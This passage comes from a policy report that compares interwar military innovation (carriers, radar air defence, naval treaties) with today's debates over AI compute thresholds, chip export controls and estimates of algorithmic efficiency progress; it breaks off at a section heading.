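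The navy learned from such games that carriers fight differently from battleships. Battleships fire steadily and can switch targets during the battle, while a carrier's planes attack all at once and then have to go back for more fuel and bombs. The number of planes a carrier can launch at once therefore matters greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two fleets have two carriers each and that it takes 40 planes to disable a carrier. If each carrier can launch 40 at once, the fleet that strikes first disables both enemy carriers before they can reply. If each can launch only 20, the first strike disables one carrier, and the other hits back.

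Joseph Reeves, who had supervised some of the games, took command of the navy's flying in 1925, including its first carrier, the *Langley*, and set about increasing the number of aircraft it could put up. The crew found better ways to use the cables that stop landing aircraft, invented crash barriers and parked planes on the deck. Within a year the number rose from 14 to 48. By the early 1930s the much larger *Lexington* and *Saratoga* carried over five times as many aircraft as British carriers did. The navy tested its ideas in annual exercises at sea, often with umpires from the college, who took the results back to the next round of games. In the exercise of early 1929 the *Saratoga* left the main fleet and staged a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal. Murray stresses that the navy tested its concepts until they failed, instead of trying to prove them right.

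Most US naval officers still expected battleships to decide a war, and the navy kept them. This was sensible in the 1920s, when carrier planes were flimsy and carried small bombs. Carrier supporters were right in the end, but a navy that had taken their advice and scrapped its battleships in 1925 would have been in danger for years. Admiral William Moffett, who ran naval aviation from 1921 to 1933, used friends in Congress to protect it. A government board recommended that only aviators command carriers, so ambitious officers went to flight school, some quite late in their careers.

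On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft put most of the Pacific Fleet's battleships out of action at Pearl Harbor. By luck, the American carriers were elsewhere. But the navy could switch to fighting with carriers at once because it already had the ships, trained crews and doctrine. Six months later, at Midway, its aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

The games didn't protect the navy from everything. In an exercise in the early 1930s the attacking side successfully struck the fleet at Pearl Harbor, but the navy didn't retain the lesson. American officers also underestimated the Japanese, which Murray links to the navy's humiliating defeat off Savo Island in August 1942. Although the navy had tested carriers very well, it went to war with a standard submarine torpedo that had undergone almost no live testing, because torpedoes were expensive. The torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode,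 and the navy didn't fix it until late 1943.

### British air defence

In the early 1930s many people in Britain believed that no defence could stop a bombing raid. The RAF's leaders had built the service around bombers, and Air Marshal Hugh Trenchard, who led it until 1930, opposed buying fighters even after he retired. A bomber could in fact cross the coast and reach London before fighters on the ground had climbed high enough to meet it, and Britain could not afford to keep enough fighters in the air all day.

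Radar solved part of this. A team under the scientist Robert Watson-Watt developed it from 1935, with the support of a government committee under Henry Tizard. Radar stations on the coast could detect aircraft far out to sea. But a radar reading was useless to a pilot unless it reached him within minutes and in a form he could act on. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who took charge of the new Fighter Command in July 1936, built the network that did this. Radar operators telephoned their readings to a central room, where staff compared them and removed errors. Once the raiders had crossed the coast, where the early radar could not track them, observers followed them with binoculars. Controllers then chose which squadrons to send and directed the pilots by radio.

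From 1936, before the radar chain was ready, RAF fighters at Biggin Hill in Kent rehearsed interceptions with simulated radar information, which taught controllers how to guide a pilot to a moving target. The system still had faults. Three days after Britain entered the war, a false alarm led British pilots to shoot down two RAF fighters. The RAF then hurried to fit its aircraft with devices that identified them as friendly. By the Battle of Britain in the summer of 1940, the system worked well enough to deny Germany control of the air over southern England.

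Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. Posen used the case to show that civilians can force a service to change, and good evidence supports him. Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence from March 1936, decided to buy more fighters than the RAF had asked for. Murray says that the government emphasised fighters largely against the service's advice. The Strategy Bridge points out that fighters were also cheaper and easier to build than bombers, which helped the civilians' case.

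Murray also supplies much of the evidence for the airmen's role. From 1931 Dowding ran the RAF's research and development, where he set the specifications for the Hurricane and Spitfire fighters and funded the first radar experiments in 1935, before Inskip was appointed. Britain already had a similar defence system in 1918, lacking only radar. It seems fairest to credit Dowding and the scientists with creating the system, and ministers with making sure it had enough fighters. If so, the case only partly supports Posen, and the same is true of Rosen's view that respected senior officers drive change.

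Bomber Command, in the same air force, had no comparable rehearsal against a realistic opponent. In August 1941, an official study of photographs found that only about a third of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had dropped their bombs within five miles of the target. The war was nearly two years old by then, and the RAF had spent much longer preparing to bomb Germany than building a radar network.

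### The naval treaties, 1919–1936

A navy's power depends on the skill of its crews and commanders as well as its ships, but no one knows how to limit that skill by treaty. After the First World War, diplomats limited what they could measure, chiefly a ship's weight and the width of its guns. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) left Germany with six old battleships and limited any replacement to 10,000 tons. The Washington Naval Treaty (1922) limited the battleships of five other powers to 35,000 tons each, with guns of up to 16 inches. It also capped the total weight of each navy's battleships, at 525,000 tons for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan. Cruisers could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit their total weight.

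The Allies probably expected that a German ship of 10,000 tons would be fit only for defending the coast. German designers asked instead how much power they could get out of each ton. Their answer was the *Deutschland*, which entered service in 1933 and had two sister ships. Shipbuilders welded most of the hull instead of riveting it, which by the usual estimate saved about 15% of the hull's weight. Diesel engines used so little fuel that the ship could cruise for about 10,000 nautical miles. It carried six 11-inch guns, each firing a shell of about 300 kilograms, so all six together fired

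6 × 300 = 1,800 kg

A British cruiser under the same 10,000-ton limit had eight 8-inch guns with shells of about 116 kilograms:

8 × 116 ≈ 930 kg

The *Deutschland* thus fired about twice the weight of shells for the same nominal tonnage. It was faster than almost any battleship able to sink it and had heavier guns than any cruiser able to catch it. Part of this advantage came from cheating, since the *Deutschland* exceeded the limit by several hundred tons and its sister ships by more, but the excess was far too small to explain the doubling.

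The other powers could have changed the rules. Germany offered to give up the ship in return for a place in the Washington system, and Britain and the United States were willing to discuss it. France refused to reopen the Treaty of Versailles and later built a new class of fast battleship in response to the German design. The German ships' striking gain in power per ton had caused more alarm than their performance in battle justified. In December 1939 three British cruisers, each weaker than the *Graf Spee*, damaged it so badly that its captain sank it off Montevideo.

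Carriers caused a different problem. The negotiators at Washington wrote their rules around battleships and did not foresee how important large carriers would become. They allowed Britain and the United States 135,000 tons of carriers each, about a quarter of their battleship allowance, and let navies turn some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into carriers instead of scrapping them. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came from this exception, as did two of the Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor. Tonnage was also a poor guide to what a carrier could do, since Reeves raised the *Langley*'s strike from 14 aircraft to 48 without changing the ship's treaty weight.

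Governments revised the naval limits slowly, at conferences years apart. The London treaty of 1930 closed two gaps that the 1922 treaty had left open for eight years. It limited total cruiser tonnage, and it covered carriers under 10,000 tons, which Japan had begun to build. The limits still did a lot of good in the meantime, as the main powers scrapped dozens of battleships and built hardly any new ones for more than a decade. The system ended in 1936 because Japan would no longer accept a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States. No government abandoned it on the grounds that aircraft had made battleships obsolete, which would have been a bad reason to drop it in 1930.

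The comparison with compute thresholds is this report's own. Tons and FLOP are both measurable stand-ins for power, and engineers learn to get more out of each. But the naval limits were caps, whereas developers whose models cross 10^25 FLOP only take on extra duties. AI developers would also try to use compute more efficiently even without legal thresholds.

### What separated success from failure

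Willingness to change is a poor guide to who did well. The British army was as keen as any in Europe to rebuild its striking power around tanks, and it suffered for it in the desert. The RAF won the Battle of Britain after ministers made it take more fighters than it wanted. Being first didn't secure a lasting advantage either. Britain had the first tanks, the first fully mechanised brigade and the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, yet by 1941 others were using all three better. This fits Tattar's argument that rivals soon catch up. The Signal gives the current example of drones, which both Ukraine and Russia now have.

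Realistic testing is a better guide, if the people in charge accept the results. The US Navy and Fighter Command found out in peacetime what their new equipment could do, and changed their methods to match. France's commander made open debate harder. The British army is the most instructive case because it ran demanding exercises, got discouraging results three times, explained them away and carried on.

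The successful forces also combined new methods with old ones. German tanks relied on infantry and artillery, American carriers joined a fleet that still had battleships, and Dowding's network extended a system from 1918. Money spent on battleships could have bought more carriers, but keeping the old methods meant that a wrong guess about the new weapon would not have been fatal. The British armoured divisions lacked this protection, and their army had to relearn its old skills during the war.

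How quickly an army must correct its mistakes depends on how much time its enemy gives it. The British took more than a year to find a better way to use tanks in the desert, but they still won there because they could retreat hundreds of miles into Egypt while new tanks and guns arrived by sea. The French found a better way to defend in about three weeks, but France fell because they could not retreat far without losing Paris.

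Five cases can't prove any of this. They are all famous, they all come from the same quarter-century, and everyone who studies them knows how they ended. Murray warns that historians who work back from a great victory or disaster tend to leave out the uncertainty and the accidents. Money, geography and the quality of the enemy also differed from case to case, so no one can isolate the effect of testing. Good testing doesn't guarantee victory either. Japan's navy trained relentlessly, had perhaps the best carrier force in the world in 1941, and lost to a country that could build far more ships.

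## Four positions on compute-centred strategy

Almost everyone in the debate over compute accepts that algorithms are becoming more efficient, but they disagree about what governments should conclude. Some researchers think efficiency is weakening the link between compute and danger, so a law based on a fixed number of FLOP is bound to fail. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, thinks efficiency makes chips more valuable and wants the United States to guard them more closely. Several specialists in AI law would keep compute thresholds if governments revise them often. Some military and economic thinkers believe that the advantage goes to whoever puts a technology to use, which takes more than chips.

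These positions are partly about different policies, so they don't exclude one another. A government could sensibly doubt the 10^25 threshold and still keep its chip controls.

### Compute as an eroding proxy

A compute threshold makes sense only if training compute is a fair guide to how dangerous a model might be. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that it is, because so much depends on how well a developer uses its compute. Better data, better training methods and new designs can make up for having less compute. Hooker notes, for example, that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon with 180 billion.

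Parameter counts overstate the compute saving in this example. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion. By the rule of thumb for training compute, Falcon took about five times as much compute as Llama, although it had 22 times as many parameters. A fivefold saving is still large enough to matter for a fixed threshold.

Training compute also leaves out much of what happens to a model after training. Extra inference and tools such as a search engine can make a model much more capable, and so more dangerous, while adding little or nothing to the FLOP total. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

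Even if the link between compute and ability stayed the same, regulators would struggle to decide where to set a compute threshold. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, but regulators need to know when it will be able to help someone build a weapon. Hooker argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting when particular abilities will appear. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved quite predictably with compute. But none of the governments that chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP explained why the number shouldn't be higher or lower.

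Hooker concludes that fixed thresholds suit stable quantities, such as blood alcohol or babies' birth weights, but not compute. Hooker proposes a relative threshold instead, like the European Union's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so moves as incomes do. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10%. If developers released 200 models in a year, regulators using a 5% threshold would examine ten of them, whether the largest took 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP to train.

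This would keep up with efficiency gains automatically, but a developer planning a training run couldn't know where its model would rank until its rivals had released theirs. The rule would also pick out the same share of models each year, however many of them were dangerous.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, agrees that more efficient algorithms make compute thresholds less effective, but draws a very different lesson. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. He asks whether governments could still stop dangerous AI development if they decided to, and considers a plan to ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. As algorithms improved, governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Eventually someone could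 train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to monitor, and if a single consumer chip were enough, the plan would be hopeless.

Barnett wants governments to secure the means of control before they need them, because training is much easier to police than use. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and no government can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. The plan would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, a serious drawback because the same research makes harmless AI cheaper. Barnett sees erosion as a reason to use compute controls while they still work, whereas Hooker concludes from it that strategy should rely less on compute.

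### Compute as the decisive input

DeepSeek's R1 model set off a fall of about 17% in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia in January 2025, and many commentators concluded that chip controls had failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that they now mattered more. The argument of Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, starts from an invented example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A method that doubles efficiency then lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million. If *b* is the budget in millions of dollars and *m* the efficiency gain, these numbers fit the formula

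score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(*m* × *b*)

Doubling efficiency adds about six points at any budget. A developer with $100 million goes from 60 to 66 and one with $10 million goes from 40 to 46, so the gap between them stays at 20 points.

Amodei argues that the gap widens because companies reinvest. In his view, better models are so valuable that developers put any savings into larger training runs, and then spend more on top. If the richer developer in the example raises its budget to $1 billion, its score rises to 86, while a rival that can't get more chips stays at 46. The gap widens here because chips are scarce for the rival, so the argument depends heavily on whether the controls really keep chips out of Chinese hands.

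On this view, DeepSeek's training cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, and judged DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, to be about a factor of two behind American models from the year before, so a training cost 4 × 2 = 8 times lower would have been normal. DeepSeek reported about $6 million, and Amodei put the cost of Anthropic's comparable model at a few tens of millions. He did not give the exact figure, which outsiders would need to check the comparison. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the change was the arrival of a new competitor.

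The policy conclusion depends on Amodei's expectation that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips. He thought smugglers might get tens of thousands into China, but a million would be very hard to hide. Well-enforced export controls could therefore determine whether China had such systems at the same time as the United States. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap, which leaves room for other factors.

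Anthropic's *2028* (2026) added the stronger claim that better algorithms are both "a function and a multiplier of compute", because researchers find them by running experiments, which need chips. In the formula above, the developer with more compute would then also get a higher *m*. Its lead would grow even if both developers' budgets rose at the same rate, unless the other developer could quickly copy its discoveries.

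The case for tighter controls in late 2026 extends this to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, identifies the central dispute as whether full self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage or play out gradually. If the advantage would be decisive and full self-improvement is close, a compute lead over the next few years could matter more than anything later.

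Safety has also become part of the argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. According to Rhodium, people who share this view think the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows too. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei also used the essay to ask Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting them abroad. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restated the aim of working with China on safety while keeping the controls. Beijing's hostile response suggests that doing both may be hard.

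### Compute as a provisional filter

Heim and Koessler grant that compute is a crude measure of risk, but they think Hooker misunderstands what a threshold is for. In their scheme, when a model exceeds the threshold, the developer mainly has to tell the regulator about it and test it. The test results then determine what precautions the developer must take, so little is lost if a large model turns out to be harmless.

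A first filter has to use something regulators can measure cheaply and early, ideally before training starts. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to danger, but nobody can run them before the model exists. The number of users is unknown until after release. Training compute is easy to estimate in advance, and the companies that rent out the chips can check it.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, also defends thresholds on grounds of cost. Without thresholds to filter models, regulators who wanted to catch dangerous ones would have to require expensive tests of every new model. Large companies could afford these tests, but many start-ups couldn't. Dropping thresholds because they are crude, as some critics suggest, would therefore make the law more burdensome.

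A compute filter will miss some dangerous models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, warns that small models with harmful abilities can go unnoticed, and that large harmless ones can overwhelm testers. It concludes that compute is "at best" an initial filter. As algorithms improve, more of the dangerous models will be small, so the filter will work only if it is kept up to date.

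Regulators have reasons to move the compute threshold in either direction, so the right change isn't obvious. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. But if tests show that models just above the threshold are harmless, regulators should raise it. Growing budgets are another reason to raise it, because, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) points out, any fixed threshold catches more models every year. A regulator might need to do both at once, exempting large models that have proved safe and adding small ones that haven't.

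The clearest statement of this position is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. The report describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary" and says that governments must be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, had urged the California working group to go further while its report was still a draft. In their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, they call updating "perhaps the most important element" of an AI policy, because any threshold will become obsolete. They also expected legislators to leave updating out. The final version of SB 1047, a California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had no way to update its scope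 except to adjust for inflation.

Arnold and Bernardo think legislators resist updating because it makes planning harder for companies, an agency might stretch its powers, and state officials may lack the expertise. They propose reviews on a fixed timetable by a named and properly funded body, and a clause stating the law's purpose, so that an agency couldn't turn a law about catastrophic risks into one about ordinary chatbots. They would also pair compute with tests of what models can do.

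These proposals are sensible, but they make the position hard to refute. Its supporters can respond to any new efficiency gain by saying that regulators should adjust the number. That reply is only as convincing as the regulators' record of adjusting it, and the naval powers of the 1920s took eight years to close two gaps in their treaty.

### Adoption as the deciding factor

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the US Army Cyber Institute, compares AI with nuclear weapons in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. The physics of the atomic bomb has been in textbooks for generations, but very few countries have built one because enriched uranium is scarce and other countries can block access to it. AI also needs physical resources, but companies sell chips around the world, and AI developers publish their methods in far more detail than any weapons laboratory would. After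 Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, outside programmers produced improved versions within weeks.

Dotterrer calls this "idea fluidity" and infers that nobody can rely on keeping a discovery to themselves, so the advantage goes to whoever has the chips, people and organisation to turn a public idea into a working system first. One of his examples is DeepSeek, which he says recombined techniques from Western research while severely short of compute. Amodei disagreed, and thought DeepSeek had plenty of chips and was not much more constrained than its American rivals.

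Compute still matters in this account, but often outside the data centre. A ship or a forward base may have no connection to one, so its models have to run on whatever hardware it has, and having the largest cluster elsewhere doesn't help. The longer the military takes to adapt a model, the more time rivals have to get hold of the same techniques. Dotterrer therefore wants the armed forces to measure themselves by how quickly they put new models into service, and notes that the US Department of Defense has set a target of thirty days from a model's public release.

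Dotterrer also finds an obstacle similar to one Rosen describes in the history of carrier aviation. The US Army's AI programme for officers lasts about four years. Officers who return from it have missed the postings they need for promotion, and they do worse than army officers as a whole. He argues that China has institutions designed to move civilian technology into military use quickly.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes an economic version of the argument, over a longer timescale, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that technologies with very broad uses, such as electricity and computers, make a country richer only once they have spread through its whole economy, which usually takes decades. Many other accounts of national power assume that a country rises by dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century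 Germany led in much of the relevant science, but the United States spread machine tools across more industries, largely because it trained so many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in important parts of the electronics industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because American firms of all kinds made better use of computers.

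If AI follows this pattern, a government should worry less about who has the best model and more about whether its hospitals, factories and small firms have people who can use a good one. But Ding and Dotterrer disagree about China. Ding has argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it, which would make its position weaker than counts of its papers and models suggest. They may be describing different things, since a state that can get a model into its army within weeks may still struggle to get it into millions of businesses.

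Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its 2026 paper, it treats adoption as a separate front in the competition and warns that China could make up for weaker models by using them more widely. But running models for a whole economy takes an enormous amount of compute. If chips are scarce, a country may be unable to adopt AI widely even when the models are free, so the importance of adoption could be an argument for chip controls.

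### The self-reliance objection

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, objected to chip controls on different grounds. According to Rhodium, Huang and others argue that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American ones. On this view, compute matters a great deal, but denying it to a large, determined country works for a while and then leaves that country with an industry it wouldn't otherwise have built. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on developing better chips.

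Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) adds that shortages push Chinese engineers to use compute more efficiently, so controls may be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow. After Huang's departure, several Chinese experts similarly told the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that further restrictions could prompt more homegrown innovation (Zhang, 2026, *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*). They have a reason to say so, since Beijing would like the controls to end.

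Anthropic replies that Beijing had been spending heavily on self-reliance for years before the controls began, through its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip fund. Anthropic also sees little evidence that Chinese chipmakers are about to catch up. Both Nvidia and Anthropic have money at stake, because Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that want to buy them. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) took DeepSeek's success as a reason for smarter controls.

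They may also be talking about different periods. Analysts quoted by Ng (2026), in *Would Jensen Huang’s fall dent China’s AI ambitions?*, expected more short-term pressure on Chinese AI companies, which would speed up the development of Chinese chips. Controls could easily set China back several years in AI and leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much the next few years matter, which again depends on recursive self-improvement.

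### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. **Who gains from efficiency?** Amodei's case needs the side with more compute to keep its lead or extend it. Hooker's needs only that developers with less compute reach dangerous abilities. Evidence that new methods work best at large scale would therefore help the case for chip controls without rescuing a fixed threshold.

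2. **Does chip scarcity still hold developers back?** If Chinese companies can smuggle, rent or make enough chips, the controls fail however much compute matters. If they can't, Dotterrer has to explain how they will run models widely enough to win by adoption. Huang's objection turns on how quickly Chinese factories improve.

3. **How fast do governments revise their rules?** Heim and Koessler's position depends on this more than any other. A threshold that regulators update on time can survive a great deal of algorithmic progress, and one that they neglect will fail in just the way Hooker predicts, even if she is wrong about the principle.

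4. **Does the military comparison hold?** People who want to drop compute rules can point to the French generals of 1940, who kept to a method after the facts had changed. People who want to keep them can point to the British army, which neglected its artillery and infantry for a promising theory about tanks. Neither example is worth much unless officials learn about AI, and fail to learn, in roughly the way that officers did about tanks.

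## How fast efficiency improves, and who gains from it

Who gains from efficiency depends on how fast the compute needed to reach a given ability is falling, and on whether new methods save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Depending on the answers, Amodei's case for chip controls and Hooker's case against fixed thresholds could both be right.

### Measuring an efficiency gain

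Researchers call the saving from a new method its compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an older method. The gain may vary with the size of the training run, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as a function of compute. Let A be the old method and A′ the new one. The gain *f* is the function for which

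A with compute *C* performs as well as A′ with compute *C* / *f*(*C*)

If *f*(*C*) = 4, the new method needs only a quarter as much compute to match what the old one did with *C*.

Suppose a small developer has 10^22 FLOP and a large one has 10^24, a hundred times as much. If *f* is 4 at every scale, the gap is unchanged, as it was with the fourfold method in the earlier example.

Now suppose instead that the gain rises with scale, according to the invented formula

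*f*(*C*) = (*C* / 10^20)^(1/3)

With the new method, the small developer can use its 10^22 FLOP to match an old-method run of 10^23 FLOP, a tenfold gain. The large developer can use its 10^24 FLOP to match an old-method run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundredfold gain. Measured in old-method compute, the gap between them has grown from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1,000, although both use the same method and neither has added chips.

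If the efficiency gain shrank with scale, the gap would narrow. Amodei's coding-task example uses a constant gain, so if real gains grow with scale, his case is stronger than in the example.

### Estimates of the rate

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues, which uses results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year, and about 22,000-fold over the whole period. They fitted a single scaling law to all the models and allowed the productivity of parameters and data to grow at a steady rate over time.

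This approach assumes that every developer has equally good methods in any given year, which Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found hard to believe. Developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If developers with better methods also train on more data, the calculation attributes some of the gains from those methods to the data and underestimates progress. If better methods let developers use less data, it overestimates progress. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, Whitfill got an estimate of 16.5% when better methods went with more data and 93% when they went with less.

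Some evidence suggests that the 2024 figure is too high. The exponent that describes how quickly a model's errors fall with extra data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so the true growth rate could be about a ninth of the estimate, and a threefold annual gain would become a gain of about 13%. Whitfill offers this calculation only as a first pass, and the 2024 paper attributes the difference in exponents to the size of the models in its data. But in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho conceded that the criticism was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

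Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, often become too easy within a year or two, so no single one can track progress for long. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, where a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. Their main estimate was that efficiency improved about sixfold a year. That figure depends heavily on how much ability rises with compute when methods stay the same, which they estimated from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

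Aaron Scher looked only at recent models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. Scher took a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to see how fast the requirement fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

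The lines ranged from twofold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a similar score about a week later with far less, but training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. When Scher left out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average only fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A commenter who thought the method unreliable still agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

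After reviewing these estimates in the February essay, Ho guessed that the compute needed for a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho described this as a loosely held personal view, not Epoch AI's.

The newest estimate, which comes from an experiment, is much lower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. They found that efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's index of its own research, *AI software progress*, had added no new estimate of the overall rate.

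| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 models, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64×, on updated data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models on one scale of ability | about 6× | 2–50× |
| Scher | Cheapest models at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× around an overall view of 20× |
| Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI | Judgement from earlier studies | about 10× | 2–50× |
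| Patel and Han | Training experiments up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The differences matter a great deal in practice. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and can't get any more. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the follower can match the leader's present model after

log 10 / log *r* years

A tenfold gain in efficiency takes a little over two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, one year if it improves tenfold, and less than seven months if it improves sixtyfold. At Patel and Han's rate, it takes five years.

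### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement, due to better methods, in the best model that a given amount of compute can produce. Catch-up is fairly easy to measure because it requires only release dates, scores and compute figures. To measure frontier progress, researchers have to extrapolate to cases that never happened, such as training with 2012 methods and 2023 levels of compute. Scher measured catch-up, which may well be faster than frontier progress because followers already know the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's published methods and model outputs.

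Distillation can make catching up appear to take very little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT model's ability with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main analysis because they wanted to know what a training run's own compute could achieve. Scher included them, arguing that developers who are catching up will use whatever models exist. Scher's choice seems right for studying who can reach a dangerous ability. Developers also disclose too little about distillation for anyone to exclude it reliably.

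The figures also only partly account for post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason. The 2024 estimate left out its benefits, and early reasoning models alone brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Later estimates include some of the benefits but rarely the compute, because developers publish little about how much post-training uses. Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most models in the sample. For a model that used a lot of post-training, such as Grok 4, leaving out that compute makes training look more efficient than it was.

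Reasoning models also shift some of the compute from training to inference. In one pair that Scher checked, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it generated so much more text while working out its answers that it cost more to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that inference efficiency is also improving, by about 3.2-fold a year for open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) on a hard science test.

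Better data explains part of the gain in training. At the largest size Patel and Han tried, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data gave a 12-fold gain, while six years of better recipes gave only a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web, and its builders trained a program to predict which text would improve a model. Beren Millidge had argued for the importance of data a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), but also saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more.

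Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most. A small model can't absorb much, so it benefits from training on only the best text, whereas a very large one needs more text than a strict filter leaves. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, cites a study in which filtering stopped helping once the training run was large enough. If so, the gain from filtering shrinks with scale and favours developers with less compute. But Patel and Han tested nothing above 10^19 FLOP and used fairly easy benchmarks, so their low overall rate may be a poor guide to the largest models.

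The cost of reproducing an old model gives a rough check on efficiency gains for small models. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later a project called nanochat matched it for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, attributes a factor of about six to cheaper hardware. That leaves a hundredfold gain from everything else, or about 1.9-fold a year. The essay also questions Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, because a company may count recovered losses as gains. For example, if a company buys more chips and the share of time they are busy falls from 60% to 40%, it may count a 1.5-fold gain when it gets back to 60%. This is speculation about how Anthropic counts, and the writer admits to having no experience of training language models.

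Higher rates are hard to reconcile with the changes developers have made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. Ho points out that the two designs are too similar to make this easy to believe.

### Gains that grow with scale

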